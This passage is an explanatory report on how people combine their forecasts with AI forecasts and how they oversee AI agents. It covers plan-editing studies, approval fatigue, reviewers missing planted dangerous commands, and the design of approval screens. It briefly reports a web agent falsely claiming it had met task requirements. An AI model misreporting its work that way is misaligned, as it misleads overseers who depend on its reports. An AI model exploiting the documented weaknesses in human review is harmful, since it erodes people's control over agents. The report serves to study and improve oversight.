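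Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test because they assigned the assistants at random. Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant nearly doubled the medians in the table, so a single bad assistant did make the crowd's median forecast less accurate. With that question included, the result reverses. The researchers conclude that assistants don't consistently make crowds' forecasts more or less accurate.

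Spiro also suggests that people and models may share errors because the models learned from what people wrote. Before ChatGPT, the crowd already tended to overestimate in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation comes from only five subject areas, so it could be chance. If the correlation is real, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get an answer that shares their bias.

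### Automated forecasters against the best people

The people in these experiments used models that are now old, except for those in Ming's study who had Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since built automated forecasters that search the news, run several models and combine their answers. On 5 September 2026, one of these became the first AI to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other automated forecasters came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people had taken the first two places in the spring cup, and that in July forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup.

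A cup has about 50 questions, so luck can decide who wins. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so combining only the best bots worked better than combining all of them.

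A third comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with human forecasts that have not been updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

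de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind over the same period. In 2025 he wrote that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and a year later he considered them close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.

The best AI systems therefore forecast about as well as the best people. Most people who use an assistant are not among the best forecasters, so the AI system alone is likely to forecast much better than they do.

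### A stronger model raises the bar

If an event has a true probability t and a forecaster says p, the Brier score they can expect is

t × (1 − t) + (p − t)²

Nobody can reduce the first part, which comes from the event's unpredictability. The second part comes from the gap between the forecast and the true probability, t. A correction helps only if it brings the forecast closer to t, which gets harder as the model improves.

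The table shows the avoidable part of the Brier score when a person who typically misses the true probability by 0.10 works with models of different quality. It assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the model's and that neither forecasts too high or too low on average.

| Model's typical miss | Model alone | Person alone | Equal average of both | Best weight on the person | Average with best weight |
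|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 80% | 0.0080 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 50% | 0.0050 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0031 | 20% | 0.0020 |

An equal average of the person's and the model's forecasts is more accurate than the model alone for the two weaker models, but less accurate for the strongest, even though the person is no less accurate than before. People who give advice a constant weight, as many seem to do, could therefore go from improving forecasts to making them worse just because their company upgraded the model. The person's forecast can still improve the strongest model's, but by much less, and only if it gets a small weight.

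The picture changes if the errors are related. A person can improve the model's forecast only if

correlation of their errors < model's typical miss / person's typical miss

With the strongest model in the table, the limit is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. Someone who reads the same news as the model and reasons the same way may exceed this limit, in which case the best weight on their opinion is zero. Someone with an unusual source may stay well below it.

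Real forecasts show that a weaker forecaster can still improve a combined forecast. In SAGE, the statistical model and the human crowd did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes markets in which people and trained software agents bet on whether a scientific result would hold up when repeated. Overall, the mixed markets did as well as or better than markets with only people or only agents, though results varied by field and the number of studies was small.

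In these cases a formula or a market combined the forecasts, so nobody had to decide how far to trust an adviser. Schoenegger and colleagues warn that a person's contribution may be temporary in any case. They point to chess, where for about ten years a human could make the difference in a human–computer pair, until computers became much stronger than people.

A forecasting platform could measure whether its users still improve the forecasts by asking for their probability before showing them the model's, then scoring the person, the model and the final answer separately. But someone who has already committed to 60% may use the model to defend that number, as Ming's validators did. To find out whether asking first affects accuracy, the platform could ask only a random half of its users for a first guess and compare the accuracy of the two halves' final answers.

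## A study of people editing an agent's plan and actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can change an agent's plan before it starts and its actions while it works. The six tasks were everyday errands such as payments and bookings, not forecasts. The experiment is still relevant to forecasting pipelines because it varied the two kinds of involvement separately and measured trust as well as results.

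### Six errands and four groups

The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, and acted in a simulation with no real money. For each task, it first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a transfer with an amount and an account number.

The analysis covers 248 people recruited online and divided into four groups of 60 to 64. The first group left both the plan and the actions to the agent. The second could edit the plan, the third could correct the actions, and the fourth could do both. Everyone did all six errands and earned about £8 an hour, plus £0.05 for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

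People who could edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. People who could correct the actions saw each one before the agent carried it out, and could approve it, describe a change in words, or choose a different action and fill in the details themselves. If they didn't like the result, they could ask the agent to try again. Nobody could change the plan once the actions began.

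The researchers picked three errands for which the agent's original plan was perfect and three for which it was flawed. The three with flawed plans were also the ones that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of a risky errand.

### How much people trusted good and bad plans

At the end, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the agent. Involvement in the plan or the actions made no significant difference to their answers.

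For every errand, participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered every requirement and gave every necessary detail. They then scored calibrated trust as

1 if the person trusted a plan rated 5, or distrusted a plan rated below 5; otherwise 0

The average score was 0.51 in the group with no involvement and 0.50 in each of the other three. Someone who trusted all six original plans would also score 0.50, because three of them were perfect. The group with no involvement nearly did this. It scored 0.11, 0.21 and 0.10 on the errands with flawed plans, which means that on average 86% of people trusted a flawed plan, compared with 87% for a perfect one.

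Being able to edit didn't make people noticeably more critical. On the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, the two groups that could edit scored between 0.07 and 0.27.

The scoring makes people look somewhat more gullible than they were. It counts trust in any plan rated below 5 as a mistake, but the agent completed one errand correctly 78% of the time with a plan rated 3. Someone who trusted that plan to work was usually right but still scored 0. On another errand, though, the agent never succeeded on its own, yet 89% of the people who left everything to it trusted its plan.

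Participants were somewhat better at judging the agent's actions than its plans. Calibrated trust in the execution was between 0.64 and 0.66 in all four groups, so involvement made no difference there either.

### Where involvement helped and where it hurt

The table shows the share of errands that ended with the correct result. Harmless extra actions, such as an unnecessary flight search, don't count as mistakes.

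| Errand | Original plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency | Flawed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2. Repay a credit card | Flawed | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 3. Book a TV repair | Flawed | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 4. Set and change an alarm | Perfect | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5. Book flights | Perfect | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
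| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | Perfect | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Full involvement gave the highest average, but only by 0.02 over no involvement, and the averages did not differ significantly.

The currency task required two transactions, buying 10,000 euros with dollars and selling 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both into one step, and the agent left one out because it turned each step into a single action. Some of the people who could edit the plan fixed this by splitting the step. Those who could correct only the actions never fixed it, because they could replace an action but couldn't add one.

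On the alarm task, people made a perfect plan worse. Its average rating fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in the group that could edit only the plan and to 4.8 in the group that could edit both the plan and the actions. The results also got worse.

The plan for the Japan trip was also perfect, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 0.06 to 0.23, though more than three quarters of the people who could have rejected the wrong itinerary still ended up with a wrong result.

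Whether plan editing is worthwhile depends on how often the plan is flawed. Suppose editing adds 0.10 to the success rate when the plan is flawed, as on the currency errand, and takes away 0.20 when it is perfect, as on the alarm errand. If q is the share of flawed plans, the average change is

0.10 × q − 0.20 × (1 − q)

Editing helps on average only if more than two thirds of the plans are flawed. That threshold is only an illustration, because the two figures behind it come from one errand each. But a better model writes fewer flawed plans, which makes editing less likely to help.

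When He and colleagues leave out the cases in which editing lowered the plan's rating, the group with full involvement reaches 0.58. A company can't leave out its own bad edits, so 0.56 is the fairer figure.

### Why a plausible plan gets through review

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times and split them 126 times, although splitting was the change the currency plan needed.

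He et al. suggest that people missed the flaws because the plans looked right. Each plan had a clear structure and covered most of the request. One participant found planning hard and mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine". People who knew more about automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust in its results was slightly less well calibrated.

The flaw in the currency plan was also not visible in its text. "Buy the euros and sell the dollars" would make sense to a person. It fails only because of a rule about how the agent turns steps into actions, which participants had to remember from a tutorial. He and colleagues propose showing the predicted action beside each step while people edit the plan. A reader would then see one transaction instead of the two requested.

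The agent still produced the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases with a perfect plan, and nobody could have caught these errors by reading the plan. In nearly half of the 235 cases, it got a detail of an action wrong, such as an amount or a date, and in most of the others it failed to produce a valid action.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found the same weakness in people who checked a web-browsing agent's work. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*,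 experienced software developers take a similar shortcut when they treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

A forecasting agent might propose to clean the meter readings, test four models on past Tuesdays and use the best one. The plan is good, but it can still produce a forecast of 375 MW instead of 500 MW if one of the readings is a false zero. The reviewer would have to look at the data to find the mistake.

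### Asking the agent to revise its plan

People can also ask the agent to improve a plan instead of editing it themselves. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study of this with 30 participants, who judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. The language model's plans were correct half the time. In one version, participants picked one of two lines and the model rewrote the plan from there.

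Participants who could have the plan revised judged an average of 1.38 out of 2 plans correctly, compared with 1.52 for those who could not and 1 expected from guessing. Their average trust at the end was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for those without revision. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study shows only that revision might raise trust without making people better at spotting errors.

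The comparison of trust is also flawed because people who used the version without revision had just learned whether the plan was correct, and half the time it wasn't, while those who had asked for a revision saw only a new plan. Still, Chen, Yang and colleagues plausibly suggest that people relax once a plan has been revised. The same model writes the new version, so it may contain the same mistake or a new one.

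Explanations significantly raised the number of correct judgements, to 1.76 out of 2. But participants learned from each explanation whether the plan was correct, and what was wrong with it if it wasn't, before they decided whether to accept it. An agent that has overlooked a false zero can't provide such an explanation, so the result is weak evidence that an agent's own reasons help people find its errors.

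### The workload of review

In the errand experiment, people who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Correcting actions also took more effort. Those who did both needed longer, and the researchers paid them for 40 minutes instead of the planned 30.

Working on a stage also made people less confident in it. The calibration scores show no sign that they lost confidence mainly in bad plans and wrong actions, which would have been useful.

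Supervising an agent can also narrow people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, people were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. However, they focused so much on the agent that they were less aware of the manipulation on the page.

How much human review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. Two forecasting agents with the same average error could also need different amounts of review, for instance if one is better at flagging forecasts that are likely to be wrong.

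### How approval habits change

The errand experiment lasted less than an hour, but people who use an agent every day can develop habits. The best data on these habits come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command.

New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving every step and start intervening when something goes wrong.

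This could be a sensible way to divide attention, but the figures don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. The increase may also partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions. But other software practitioners describe a similar change. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), participants tended to supervise the agent less closely as their confidence in it grew, and 30.8% of survey respondents said they review an agent's changes step by step.

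Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they look at plans more closely than at individual commands. But they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the figure doesn't show how many flawed plans they catch.

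A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that people miss errors. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue or habit can explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but even fresh testers missed about five out of six. Giving reviewers more breaks would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, since nothing of theirs was at risk.

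An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making the check the default in its product, but did not report how many harmless commands it blocked in the experiment. The gap is large enough that the check was very probably better at catching these commands. However, the commands were clearly dangerous, and a forecast that is 10% too high has no such obvious sign of danger for a person or a program to detect.

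### Ways to keep reviewers attentive

One remedy is to change what reviewers see when they decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each approved or denied 12 actions by an agent. Half of the actions violated the user's instructions, often in ways that only the earlier steps revealed. For example, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which seems acceptable, but several steps earlier it had copied the raw invoices into that file.

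The researchers compared four approval screens, each with 20 volunteers.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
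| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the adjusted reduction relative to the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, which includes no effect. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps; volunteers approved 7 of 30 on each screen.

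Better decisions also took longer. At the median times, 100 decisions take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the stated consequence. The volunteers may also have been unusually alert, because they made only 12 decisions and half of the actions were forbidden. The experiment doesn't show whether stating the consequence would still help on the fiftieth request of the day, after 49 harmless ones.

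A forecasting agent could use the same idea. Instead of asking an operator to approve "an average of the last four Tuesdays", it could state that the 6 pm forecast will be 375 MW, that three of the four readings were close to 500 MW, and that the fourth was zero, which lowers the average by 125 MW. The operator would then have a reason to ask about the meter.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that caused a test to fail, but often missed those that passed the available tests, even when they felt very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect. Similarly, an operator might check only that the forecast curve is smooth. A better check would be to leave out last Tuesday's data and see how much the forecast changes.

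A convenient display can make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed a task's requirements, put a green check mark beside those the agent claimed to have met, and showed the agent's assumptions. Twelve people used both this interface and an ordinary one. They found errors faster with the new interface, but their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that the check marks contributed to this, since the agent sometimes claimed to have met a requirement when it hadn't.

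Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and build pauses into the agent's work. These are reasonable ideas from research on older kinds of automation, but the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. A company could test them much as Anthropic tested permission requests, by planting a known error in a small share of the forecasts, counting how many errors the reviewers catch, and removing any they miss before anyone uses the forecasts.

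### From errands to forecasts

Errands and forecasts differ mainly in when a reviewer can know that something is wrong. Anyone who reads the request for the Japan trip can see at once that an itinerary leaves out Nara, but an operator who reads a forecast of 500 MW for 6 pm tomorrow can't find out how good it was until then.

Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. The calibration score from the errand experiment needs a plan or result that is simply right or wrong, so it doesn't work for a single forecast. Researchers would have to compare people's trust with the agent's errors over many days.

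Each errand request also contained all the necessary information, so participants could help only by noticing mistakes. The weak results therefore don't rule out that a person with private information would improve a forecast, as company planners sometimes do.

Some steps of a forecasting pipeline do resemble errands, and a reviewer can check them immediately. Suppose a utility asks for separate forecasts for the city and the airport, and the agent's plan covers both in one step. The agent may deliver only one of them, as with the currency errand, but a reviewer can catch this by comparing the plan with the request. A reviewer can also catch a wrong deadline, a wrong unit, or an input that won't arrive in time.

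Software can also run many of these checks, without the fatigue people may feel after 50 requests. People would then have more time to judge things the request doesn't specify, such as whether a 10% cut for a holiday is too large. The errand experiment provides little evidence of how well they would do this.
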